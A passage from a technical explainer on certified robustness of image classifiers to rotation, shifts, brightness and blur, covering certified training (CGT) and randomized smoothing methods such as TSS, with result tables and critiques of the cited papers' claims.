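3. It multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the products for each new pixel.

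A 28 × 28 image has 784 × 784 = 614,656 pairs. Typically, more than 99% of the weights are exactly zero, so FGV stores only the nonzero weights, their positions, and a count of how many belong to each new pixel. IBP then carries the resulting pixel intervals through the network.

FGV computed rotation bounds for 256 MNIST images in 0.0029 seconds, compared with 33.1 seconds for the interval method in Semantify-NN. Semantify-NN runs on a CPU, one image at a time. Under the same conditions, without a GPU, FGV took 0.25 seconds, which is still about 135 times faster.

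The paper's headline speed-up of 60 to 42,600 times compares the time per image for FGV on CGT-trained networks with that for DeepG on adversarially trained ones. For MNIST rotations, FGV takes 0.00045 seconds and DeepG takes 19.1. The two systems use different pixel bounds, network verifiers and networks, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference in speed between algorithms on the same task. FGV also depends on how the network was trained, which is why it reached only 23% on DeepG's CIFAR10 network.

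### What CGT certified

The table gives accuracies in percent. DeepG's certified accuracy comes from 100 test images, and CGT's from all 10,000.

| Allowed transformations, up to the stated limit | DeepG clean | DeepG certified | CGT clean | CGT certified | CGT, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 99.1 | 86 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST: translation 2 pixels, both axes | 99.1 | 77 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 0.009 s |
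| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3 | 34 | 99.1 | 92.6 | 0.005 s |
| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2 | 72 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 0.024 s |
| CIFAR10: rotation 10° | 71.2 | 65 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 68.5 | 39 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 0.26 s |
| CIFAR10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2 | 43 | 71.3 | 42.3 | 2.7 s |

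The largest gain, from 34% to 92.6%, is on the first combination of four MNIST transformations. The gains on CIFAR10 are less consistent. On the same 100 images that DeepG used, CGT certified 65% for rotation, the same as DeepG, and 49% for the combination of four transformations, compared with DeepG's 43%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training a network for a fast, loose verifier works better than applying precise bounds to a network without such training. Super-DeepG reached 98% on MNIST rotations without certified training, which weakens this conclusion for that task. However, CGT reduced the computation for each proof.

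### Which part of the training matters?

Yang and colleagues also compared CGT with three simpler training methods, using FGV to certify the networks. The first method used only random augmentation. The second added an adversarial pixel change to each augmented image. The third added the same interval around every pixel of the augmented image and used IBP in the loss.

| Training | MNIST shifts, clean | MNIST shifts, certified | CIFAR10 rotation, clean | CIFAR10 rotation, certified |
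|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 99.4 | 0 | 83.7 | 0.04 |
| Augmentation + adversarial pixel changes | 99.4 | 0 | 76.7 | 38.8 |
| Augmentation + equal pixel intervals | 98.5 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| CGT | 99.2 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 63.2 |

Most of the gain in certified accuracy on MNIST came from putting bounds into the loss. This raised it from zero to 82.6% even with equal intervals, and fitting the intervals to the transformation added another seven percentage points. The fitted intervals vary widely in width because pixels on the edge of a stroke change a lot under a small shift, while a digit's black surroundings barely change. During MNIST training, the average width was 0.041, while the widest interval in an image averaged 0.334.

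The comparison on CIFAR10 is less fair to equal intervals. Those intervals extended 2/255 either way, so each was about 0.016 wide. CGT's intervals averaged 0.00027, nearly 60 times narrower. Some of CGT's advantage, especially its 18 points of clean accuracy, may come from training against much smaller changes rather than from the geometric shape of its intervals. Training with narrower equal intervals would have tested this.

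CGT added little to the training time. A pass through CIFAR10 took 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 for augmentation alone and 7.5 for adversarial pixel changes.

### A network that predicts steering angles

A steering network outputs an angle instead of a class, so a proof limits how far that angle can move when the image changes. CGT's regression loss pulls the network's prediction and both of its proven bounds, $\underline f$ and $\overline f$, towards the correct angle $y$:

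$$L=\kappa\,\ell\big(f(T(x,\theta)),y\big)+\frac{1-\kappa}{2}\Big[\ell(\underline f,y)+\ell(\overline f,y)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the squared error. Yang and colleagues tested this on 66 × 200 pixel colour images of road scenes from the Udacity self-driving dataset, with rotations of up to 2°. They compared it with ordinary augmentation and with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting.

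| Training | Mean error | Certified mean error | Mean width of the proven range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation + dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

A proven range of 180° allows every possible steering angle, so the first proof guarantees nothing. The interval bounds couldn't rule out that a 2° rotation makes the network swing the wheel from one side to the other, but that doesn't mean it does. CGT reduced the proven range to 5.43° and lowered the ordinary error from 6.07° to 5.36°. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower error to reduced overfitting, since dropout also lowered it.

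The figures are averages over test images, so the bounds for some scenes may be much wider. The proof also covers only rotations of individual recorded images, not the changes in view that follow when the car acts on a wrong steering angle.

### How much clean accuracy does a proof cost?

On MNIST, certified training barely lowers clean accuracy. For CIFAR10 rotations, CGT's clean accuracy was 3.2 points lower than with augmentation alone, but 63% of images could be certified instead of almost none.

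Widening the training intervals raises certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and eventually the loss of clean accuracy lowers certified accuracy too. For CIFAR10 with rotation and shearing, training intervals as wide as the certification pieces gave 73.5% clean and 45.6% certified accuracy. Intervals twice as wide gave 70.1% and 51.0%, and intervals three times as wide gave 66.6% and 50.8%.

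The trade-off looks much worse on TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger WideResNet. For comparison, the last column repeats Super-DeepG's results on 100 images for a network with 59% clean accuracy and no geometric training.

| Range | Seven layers, clean | Seven layers, certified | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, certified | Super-DeepG, certified |
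|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing 2% | 27.3 | 18.7 | 35.5 | 25.7 | 48 |
| Scaling 2% | 26.1 | 15.2 | 33.1 | 21.3 | 36 |
| Rotation 5° | 26.0 | 13.1 | 32.2 | 17.4 | 18 |

The network without certified training has far higher clean accuracy and at least matches the certified accuracy of both CGT networks. With a sample of 100 images, the uncertainty is up to about ten points, too small to explain the difference for shearing. The two studies used different networks and training recipes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of CGT. But it suggests that training for interval bounds can lose many correct predictions that a more precise verifier could have certified. CGT's proofs were faster, taking between 0.06 and 1 second per image, compared with 3 to 4 seconds for Super-DeepG.

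### Newer methods for pixel noise

Researchers working on pixel noise have since found better trade-offs by combining attacks with interval bounds. One approach mixes the loss on an attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$, which is at most the worst-case loss, with the loss from the bounds, which is at least as large:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell(\hat f,y)$$

A larger $\alpha$ favours provability over accuracy. Another approach, SABR, first runs an attack and then bounds the network only over a small box around the image the attack finds. The box doesn't cover all the allowed noise, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier checks the full set of allowed noise after training.

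*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) extends this idea to universal perturbations, where an attacker must use the same pixel change on many images. On CIFAR10 with changes of up to 8/255, SABR took 238 minutes to train and the new method took 4.2 times as long.

CGT's loss resembles these methods but uses a random transformation instead of an attack. One could draw ten random angles, keep the one with the highest loss, and place the interval around it. This would combine worst-of-10 training with a certified term and require a few extra runs of the network. Yang and colleagues note that their loss is also easy to adapt to CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds during training. No published work appears to have tested the newer combinations of attacks and bounds on rotation or scaling.

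Their value for geometric robustness is hard to predict from the results on pixel noise. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report that IBP training gave 78% certified accuracy on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR10, where adversarial training reached 94% certification for small perturbations. They used a much more precise verifier than IBP, which helps explain why adversarially trained networks did well. Poor tuning might also explain some of IBP training's failures. According to an automated summary on PulseAugur, a comparison of certified-training methods over many settings found that earlier work had undertuned many of the methods.

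*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) uses sets of inputs to train networks that control a robot from camera images. The paper evaluates these networks by drawing one random change in the camera's pose for each starting state and measuring how far the robot's actions change. Such samples can support a statistical guarantee, but not a proof for every camera pose in the range.

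### Certified training against motion blur

*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) extends certified training beyond pixel noise to blur. It is motivated by motion blur from a shaking camera, which can cause vision models to fail in critical applications. The paper's 20 July 2026 listing on the website Situational Intelligence describes this problem but gives no certified accuracies.

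Blur suits certified training because its pixel bounds are simple. In Brückner and Lomuscio's encoding, each pixel changes linearly with the blur strength $z$, so training with a CGT-style loss could draw a random strength and bound the network's output over $z\pm\nu$. For example, a pixel whose blurred value is $0.9-0.3z$ would get the interval $0.75\pm0.03$ for $z=0.5\pm0.1$. Pixels in areas of uniform colour would get an interval of zero width, because blur doesn't change them. Using equal intervals for all pixels would train the network against changes that blur can't cause in those areas.

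The pixel intervals would be exact and could be computed without interpolation weights. But IBP would still ignore that all pixels share the same $z$, so both training and certification would probably need to divide the range of strengths into narrow pieces.

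## How does randomized smoothing certify brightness changes, shifts and blur?

Bound-based verifiers and certified training track a set of images through every layer, which has mostly limited them to small networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it also works on large networks. It certifies a smoothed classifier rather than the original network, which is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the base classifier's most probable prediction over random changes to the input.

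### Noise on the pixels

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. From a base classifier $f$ they build the smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ gives the most common answer with probability at least $p_A$, and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$. They prove that $g$ returns the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

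$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The theorem holds for any $f$. It is also tight, because for any larger distance there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ whose smoothed answer changes.

On ImageNet, randomized smoothing certified 49% of images at a distance of 0.5 and 12% at a distance of 3. Brightness changes move an image much farther. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so adding 0.1 to each one moves the image a distance of $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39.

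### Noise on the parameters

One can instead randomise the transformation parameter, for example by drawing a random brightness offset for each copy of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P\big(f(T(x,\varepsilon))=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Suppose the parameters add, so that applying $\alpha$ and then $\varepsilon$ equals applying $\alpha+\varepsilon$ once. If an attacker brightens the image by $\alpha$, the vote runs over the same family of images as before, but with the offsets centred on $\alpha$ instead of 0. The attack therefore only shifts the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian, however many pixels the image has.

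The radius follows from asking how much damage that slide can do. For a positive $\alpha$, the worst base classifier gives the correct answer only at the lowest offsets, below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, because the curve moves away from them. Its probability of a correct answer falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\Big)$$

By the same argument, a rival class gains most if its answers lie at the highest offsets, and its probability rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\alpha/\sigma)$. The correct class stays ahead as long as

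$$\alpha<\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The formula is the same as for pixel noise, but the radius is now a brightness offset instead of a distance between images. With $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $1.28\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 0.4, the certificate covers every offset up to 0.51. At an offset of 0.4, the correct class still gets at least 61% of the vote.

### What a finite number of samples can prove

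Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class wins. A standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, turns the count into a lower limit on $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. They set $p_B$ to one minus this limit. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

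If all $n$ copies agree, the lower limit is $0.001^{1/n}$. For 1,000 copies this is 0.993, so the radius can't exceed about $2.46\sigma$, even if the network never makes a mistake. With 100,000 copies, the maximum radius is still only about $3.81\sigma$.

A larger $\sigma$ allows larger changes to be certified but makes the images harder for the base classifier to classify. Researchers therefore usually train the base classifier on images with the same kind of random change used in the vote.

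### Resolvable transformations

*TSS* extends the argument to transformations whose parameters combine without simply adding. It calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with another parameter:

$$T\big(T(x,\alpha),\beta\big)=T\big(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta)\big)$$

The function $\gamma_\alpha$ must be smooth and reversible. If $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha+\beta$, the transformation is additive. Rotation and scaling are not resolvable because each application interpolates the pixels again, so they need a different treatment.

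For a resolvable transformation, an attack $\alpha$ replaces the noise $\varepsilon$ with $\gamma_\alpha(\varepsilon)$. The worst base classifier gives correct answers where the new noise is rarest relative to the old. This analysis works for any noise distribution with a known density, so one can choose the distribution to suit the transformation.

**Shifts.** An image can move left or right and up or down, so *TSS* draws both the horizontal and vertical shifts from Gaussian noise centred on zero. It rounds each shift to whole pixels, which avoids interpolation, and fills the gap at the border by mirroring the image.

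Shifts that fill the vacated pixels with a mirror image are not additive at the border, although the paper treats them as additive. Shifting a row of four pixels $a,b,c,d$ one step to the right gives $b,a,b,c$, and a second step gives $a,b,a,b$, but a single shift of two steps gives $c,b,a,b$. A mismatch remains even if the mirror image repeats the border pixel. The proof holds exactly for cyclic (wrap-around) shifts, but with mirrored borders it needs an extra allowance for the pixels that differ.

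**Brightness and contrast.** *TSS* adds an offset $b$ and then multiplies by a positive factor $e^k$, so the result is $e^k(x+b)$. Doing this twice gives

$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big)=e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\big)$$

The contrast parameters add, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness offset. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviations $\sigma$ for $k$ and $\tau$ for $b$, an attack therefore changes the spread of the brightness noise as well as its centre. Gaussian noise suits this case because rescaling it gives another Gaussian. *TSS* first converts $p_A$ and $p_B$ into bounds $\tilde p_A$ and $\tilde p_B$ for the rescaled noise, then certifies every attack $(k,b)$ with

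$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{k}{\sigma}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{b}{e^{-k}\tau}\Big)^2}<\frac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_B)\big)$$

For example, suppose both standard deviations are 0.4, $p_A$ is 0.9, and an attacker adds an offset of 0.2 and raises the contrast by 20%. The conversion lowers 0.9 to 0.88, which makes the right side 1.18. The left side is smaller, at 0.75, so the certificate holds.

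**Gaussian blur** uses a kernel whose weights form a bell curve. Blurring with variance $\alpha$ and then with variance $\beta$ is the same as blurring once with variance $\alpha+\beta$. Gaussian noise can be negative but the amount of blur can't, so *TSS* uses exponential noise, which has density $\lambda e^{-\lambda s}$ for $s\ge0$.

If an attacker blurs the image by $\alpha$, the total blur always exceeds $\alpha$, and the base classifier's answers at lower blurs no longer count. At worst, all of those were correct. Above $\alpha$, the density is $e^{\lambda\alpha}$ times what it was, so the probability of a mistake grows from $1-p_A$ to at most $e^{\lambda\alpha}(1-p_A)$. The correct class keeps its majority if this stays below one half, which means

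$$\alpha<\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}$$

For $p_A=0.9$ and noise with a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 16.1, compared with 12.8 from the Gaussian formula. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, exponential noise also gave a larger average certified radius than uniform noise or Gaussian noise folded onto the positive side.

### What TSS certified

The table gives the ImageNet results in percent. *TSS* used 500 test images, 100,000 samples per image and an error allowance of 0.1%. The last two columns show the accuracy of the smoothed classifier and of an ordinary network, which has a clean accuracy of 74.4%, under the strongest attack tried.

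| Allowed change | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, variance up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Brightness, up to 0.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast 40%, brightness 0.4 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| All four: blur 10, shift 10 pixels, contrast 20%, brightness 0.2 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |

For brightness and blur, the certified accuracy is within about a percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so a better proof could raise the certified accuracy only slightly. For shifts, the gap is 19 percentage points.

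Part of that gap comes from the sampling ceiling. With a standard deviation of 20 pixels, a shift of 100 pixels is $5\sigma$. That is too large to certify with 100,000 samples, so certified accuracy was 0.0%. It rose to 50.0% with a standard deviation of 30 pixels and 55.4% with 40 pixels, where the shift is $2.5\sigma$. Similarly, certifying a blur of variance 36 using exponential noise with a standard deviation of 5 would require the base classifier to be right on more than 99.96% of the random blurs, and no images were certified. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, 51.6% and 48.4% of images were certified.

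VeriVis certifies whole-pixel shifts by trying them all. A circle with a radius of 100 pixels contains about 31,400 shifts, fewer than a third of the samples that smoothing uses. Unlike smoothing, this method gives an exact result, and it works with any padding rule. However, smoothing certified more ImageNet images in the comparison in *TSS*, 50.0% against 43.2% for VeriVis.

### Clipping and rounding

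The brightness and contrast certificates in *TSS* assume that pixel values are not clipped. Clipping breaks the rule that successive offsets add. Brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3 clips it to 1, so darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Clipping the image just before the base classifier doesn't solve this, because the attacked photograph has already lost its brightest detail. The 70.0% result for brightness therefore applies to an ordinary photograph only if the attack pushes no pixel below 0 or above 1.

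Rounding causes a similar problem. In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko (2021) call a setting without clipping or rounding "idealized" and consider it unrealistic, since an attacker usually has only a digital image. They studied gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power $\gamma$. A power below 1 brightens the image and a power above 1 darkens it. Pixel values between 0 and 1 stay in that range, so nothing clips.

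Gamma factors multiply, since $(x^{\gamma})^{\beta}=x^{\gamma\beta}$, and the factor that changes nothing is 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which allows Gaussian noise on $\log\gamma$. Muravev and Petiushko instead draw the factor itself from a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided curve over the positive numbers, scaled so that half the draws fall below 1. With $p_B=1-p_A$, the certificate covers all factors between

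$$\gamma_1=\sqrt{\frac{\ln p_A}{\ln(1/2)}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma_2=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1-p_A)}{\ln(1/2)}}$$

For $p_A=0.9$, the range is 0.39 to 1.82. It extends further towards brightening, where the factor can shrink 2.6-fold, than towards darkening. On CIFAR10, Rayleigh noise gave better certificates than uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise for small factors, but not for all factors.

Nesting one vote inside another allows for rounding to 8 bits per colour. For every random gamma factor, an inner vote over pixel noise makes the answer robust to a small Euclidean error, so the number of evaluations is the product of the two sample sizes. For factors between 0.86 and 1.15, a limit of 0.18 on the rounding error covered 90% of cases. The other 10%, plus 1% for uncertainty about that limit, must be subtracted from $p_A$. Certified accuracy dropped sharply, partly because of this subtraction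 and partly because the nested vote left fewer samples for the gamma factors. For brightness, the same method would also have to cover clipping errors, which can be far larger than rounding errors.

### A numerical method for any combination

Each new combination of transformations in *TSS* needs its own derivation. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, replace the derivation with a numerical procedure that accepts any combination of resolvable transformations. Let $h(\beta)$ be the smoothed probability of the correct class after a transformation $\beta$. They limit how fast $h$ can change as $\beta$ changes by a product $p(h)\,g(\beta)$, then add up the limit along a path from the untransformed image, at $\beta_0$, to $\beta$. Writing $\hat g(\beta)$ for the total of $g$ along the path, the prediction holds if

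$$\hat g(\beta)<\xi(1/2)-\xi\big(1-h(\beta_0)\big),\qquad \xi(h)=\int\frac{dh}{p(h)}$$

For one additive parameter with Gaussian noise, $\xi(h)$ is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(h)$ and the condition reduces to the earlier radius. In harder cases, the method draws many random parameters and computes how strongly the density at each one changes with $\beta$. Sorting these values identifies the base classifier whose vote would change fastest, which gives the limit. This calculation is done once for each network and transformation, and takes at most a few minutes.

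They compared certified accuracy on ImageNet with 1,000 samples per image:

| Allowed change | Korzh and colleagues | *TSS* |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Contrast factor 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Shift ±56 pixels, both axes | 49% | 28% |
| Shift ±56 pixels, both axes, brightness ±0.2 | 46% | 2% |

For gamma factors between 1 and 2, their method certified 66%, compared with 54% for the method of Muravev and Petiushko.

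The large gains for shifts are hard to explain. Shifts and brightness changes are additive here and the noise is Gaussian, so the formula in *TSS* is already tight, and no valid method can certify more from the same votes. The gap must come from differences in the networks or the evaluation, or from errors in the numerical limits. In the last row, a shift of 56 pixels along both axes with a brightness change of 0.2 lies about $2.7\sigma$ from the centre of the noise. The largest distance that can be certified with 1,000 samples is $2.46\sigma$, so the 46% can't hold at that corner of the range.

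Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that numerical schemes introduce errors and show that the limits settle as the number of samples grows. However, their stated error rate of 0.1% covers only the estimate of $h$, not the estimates of $\xi$ and $\hat g$.

### Is a probabilistic certificate good enough?

Smoothing certifies that the ideal vote, over infinitely many random copies, doesn't change anywhere in the range. The base classifier may still fail at some transformations in that range. The deployed system also votes over finitely many copies, so its answer can differ from the ideal one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter have the system abstain when the vote is close, which keeps the probability of returning a different answer from the ideal vote to at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, their system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. They point out that an attacker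 could force it to abstain much more often by choosing a change that leaves the vote nearly tied. An aircraft's landing system would need a fallback for when the classifier abstains.

At an error rate of 0.1%, a million certificates could include about a thousand false ones, which may be too many for a safety-critical system. The rate is explicit, and lowering it takes little extra computation. With 3,000 agreeing samples instead of 1,000, the same lower limit of 0.993 holds with an error probability of one in a billion. At that level, a mismatch between the formula and the camera, such as clipping, is a much more likely cause of failure than an unlucky sample. The error probability covers only the random draws, not whether the winning class is correct.

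Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter 110 seconds, and *TSS* reports roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds, depending on the transformation. Predicting without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds for 100 samples. Developers can therefore certify a test set in advance and only run predictions in use, but then no certificate covers the new images.

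### Fewer samples, and vision-language models

Using far fewer samples often reduces the certified radius only slightly. If the correct class wins 90% of the votes, 1,000 samples certify a radius of about $1.11\sigma$, and 100,000 certify $1.26\sigma$. The extra samples matter mainly for certifying radii near the maximum.

Two papers from 2026 change what the guarantee means. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once, approximates how noise would spread its scores, and samples from that approximation. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The paper claims formal guarantees, but its confidence interval accounts only for sampling error and doesn't limit how far the approximation can be from the network's real behaviour.

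In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tune a test on a set of representative images, without training a new network. On average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test when an attack has flipped the prediction. On ImageNet, the test needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, and certified 56% of images compared with 70% for standard smoothing. Because the 5% is an average, the rate can be much higher for some kinds of image, such as night scenes, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular input or group.

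Vision-language models answer in sentences, so the votes would scatter over many wordings. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a second model that sorts the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or groups answers with the same meaning. They then count the votes for each class. They also argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough, which matters when each sample requires generating text. Like the two papers from 2026, this one adds noise to the pixels. The counting step would be the same for random brightness or blur, but the paper doesn't certify robustness to either.

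The sorting model makes mistakes too. If it confuses the two classes at the same rate $\epsilon$ in both directions, and $\bar q$ is the lower limit from the counted votes, then the true probability is at least

$$\bar p=\frac{\bar q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

For $\bar q$ above one half, this is never lower than $\bar q$, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that $\bar q$ is safe to use without knowing $\epsilon$, as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half. That conclusion depends on the errors being symmetric. Suppose 45% of a model's answers are harmless, and the sorting model labels one in five harmful answers as harmless but never labels a harmless answer as harmful. It then labels 56% of the answers as harmless, and with enough samples the procedure would certify "harmless" even though most of the model's answers are harmful.

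## How does smoothing handle rotation and scaling?

The radius formula for brightness, shifts and blur requires two changes in a row to equal one larger change. Rotation and scaling do not meet this requirement. For example, rotating a photograph by 10° and then by 20° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°, because the software interpolates twice instead of once.

Shifting a single row of pixels sideways shows the effect. When the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 is shifted half a pixel to the right, interpolation averages neighbouring pixels and gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas one whole-pixel shift of the original row gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Both results are centred on the same pixel, but the double shift spreads the content over three pixels. The two rows are a Euclidean distance of 0.61 apart.

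If an attacker rotates an image $x$ by 10°, the smoothed classifier receives $T(x,10°)$ and votes over the images $T(T(x,10°),\varepsilon)$ for random angles $\varepsilon$. These images have been interpolated twice, but the proof requires a vote over $T(x,10°+\varepsilon)$, where each image is interpolated only once. The network could classify the two sets of images differently, so the formula doesn't apply to the actual vote unless the difference is proven not to affect the guarantee.

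### A second vote over pixel noise

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, bound the interpolation error and then make the classifier robust to pixel changes of that size. For an attack $\alpha$ and a random angle $\varepsilon$, the error is

$$\big\|\,T(T(x,\alpha),\varepsilon)-T(x,\alpha+\varepsilon)\,\big\|_2$$

Suppose the distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle never exceeds some limit $E$. For each randomly rotated image, an inner vote adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and computes the certified radius of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If that radius is larger than $E$, the inner vote gives the same answer for the doubly rotated image and the singly rotated one. The outer vote, over random angles, counts only answers whose radius is larger than $E$. Those answers also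 hold for the singly rotated images used in the proof, so the radius formula works for angles again.

The sample sizes multiply, as in Muravev and Petiushko's nested vote for rounding, so 1,000 angles with 1,000 noisy copies each require a million runs of the network.

The certificate is valid only if the limit $E$ holds, and Fischer and colleagues offer three kinds of guarantee. A heuristic guarantee has no proven limit. A distributional guarantee uses a limit that holds for images from a given distribution, so an unusual photograph can exceed it. An individual guarantee uses a limit computed for the image being classified.

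According to *TSS*, the distributional method, DistSPT, uses interval bounds to limit the error. On ImageNet these bounds were too slow and too loose, so Fischer and colleagues estimated the error from samples instead. The resulting guarantee covers an attacker who tries ten random rotations and picks the worst, but not one who can choose any angle. Certified accuracy under this weaker guarantee was 16% for rotations of up to 30°.

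### When the image arrives already rotated

The interpolation error depends on the original image, but a deployed system may receive only the rotated one, without the angle. Rotating the image back wouldn't recover the original, because interpolation loses information. In the half-pixel example, a received value of 0.5 could be the average of 0 and 1, of 1 and 0, or of 0.5 and 0.5. A safe limit on the error has to cover every original that could have produced the received image.

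Fischer and colleagues obtain individual certificates either by bounding the error statistically or by inverting the transformation while the system runs. Since the inversion can't recover a single image, they compute a range of values for each original pixel at each possible angle, then bound the interpolation error over all of these ranges. A wide range of possible angles makes this harder because more originals are compatible with the image the system received.

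*TSS* points out that this individual method, IndivSPT, gives a different guarantee from most certification methods. It starts from a transformed image and certifies that the prediction matches the one for the unseen original. DeepG and *TSS* start from the original and certify that no transformation in the range changes the prediction, so their percentages are not comparable with IndivSPT's. The first guarantee suits a photograph from an unknown source, while the second suits a test set of upright photographs.

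### Adding noise to the source positions

Another option is to add the noise before interpolating. Let $p$ be the list of source positions, one for each pixel, and $x(p)$ the image that results from interpolating at those positions. A deformation field $\psi$ moves each source position by its own small amount. These movements add exactly, so an attack $\psi$ and random noise $\varepsilon$ together give

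$$x(p+\psi+\varepsilon)$$

with only one interpolation. DeformRS smooths a classifier over this deformation field. With Gaussian noise, the usual formula gives a radius for the total size of the deformation, $\|\psi\|_2$, which covers every possible warp of that size. One can also put the noise on a few parameters, such as an angle, and get a radius for those parameters.

The version for arbitrary warps is a poor way to certify rotations. Turning a 32 × 32 image by 1° moves the source positions by about 0.23 pixels on average, but over 1,024 pixels this adds up to a Euclidean norm of 7.3. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius can't exceed $3.81\sigma$, so certifying even this rotation requires noise that displaces every pixel independently with a standard deviation of about 1.9 pixels. Adding noise to the angle avoids this because it moves all the pixels together.

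Both versions need the original pixels. If someone has already rotated the photograph and saved it, adding noise to the source positions interpolates it a second time, which brings back the original problem.

### Sweeping through the angles

For rotation and scaling, *TSS* drops the vote over angles. Its smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and nothing else, so an attacked image goes through only one interpolation. The angles come in when someone certifies an image:

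1. Choose $N$ evenly spaced angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$ across the range and rotate the original image to each of them.
2. Run the pixel-noise vote on each rotated image and check that it returns the correct class. Let $R$ be the smallest certified radius among them.
3. Find a proven limit $M$ on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one.
4. Issue the certificate if $M<R$.

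Every rotated image then lies inside the certified ball around one of the sampled images. A single ball around the original image that contained them all would be too large to certify, so the method covers the curve of rotated images with hundreds of small balls.

The third step needs a Lipschitz constant. Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the squared distance between the image at angle $\alpha$ and the sampled image at $\alpha_i$. Between each pair of neighbouring samples, *TSS* measures this distance at $n$ further angles $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$ and computes

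$$M_i=\frac12\max_j\,\min\big\{g_i(\gamma_j)+g_i(\gamma_{j+1}),\;g_{i+1}(\gamma_j)+g_{i+1}(\gamma_{j+1})\big\}+\frac{L\,(b-a)}{(N-1)(n-1)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the range and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the squared distances. The last term allows for whatever happens between the measured angles. The limit $M$ is the square root of the largest $M_i$.

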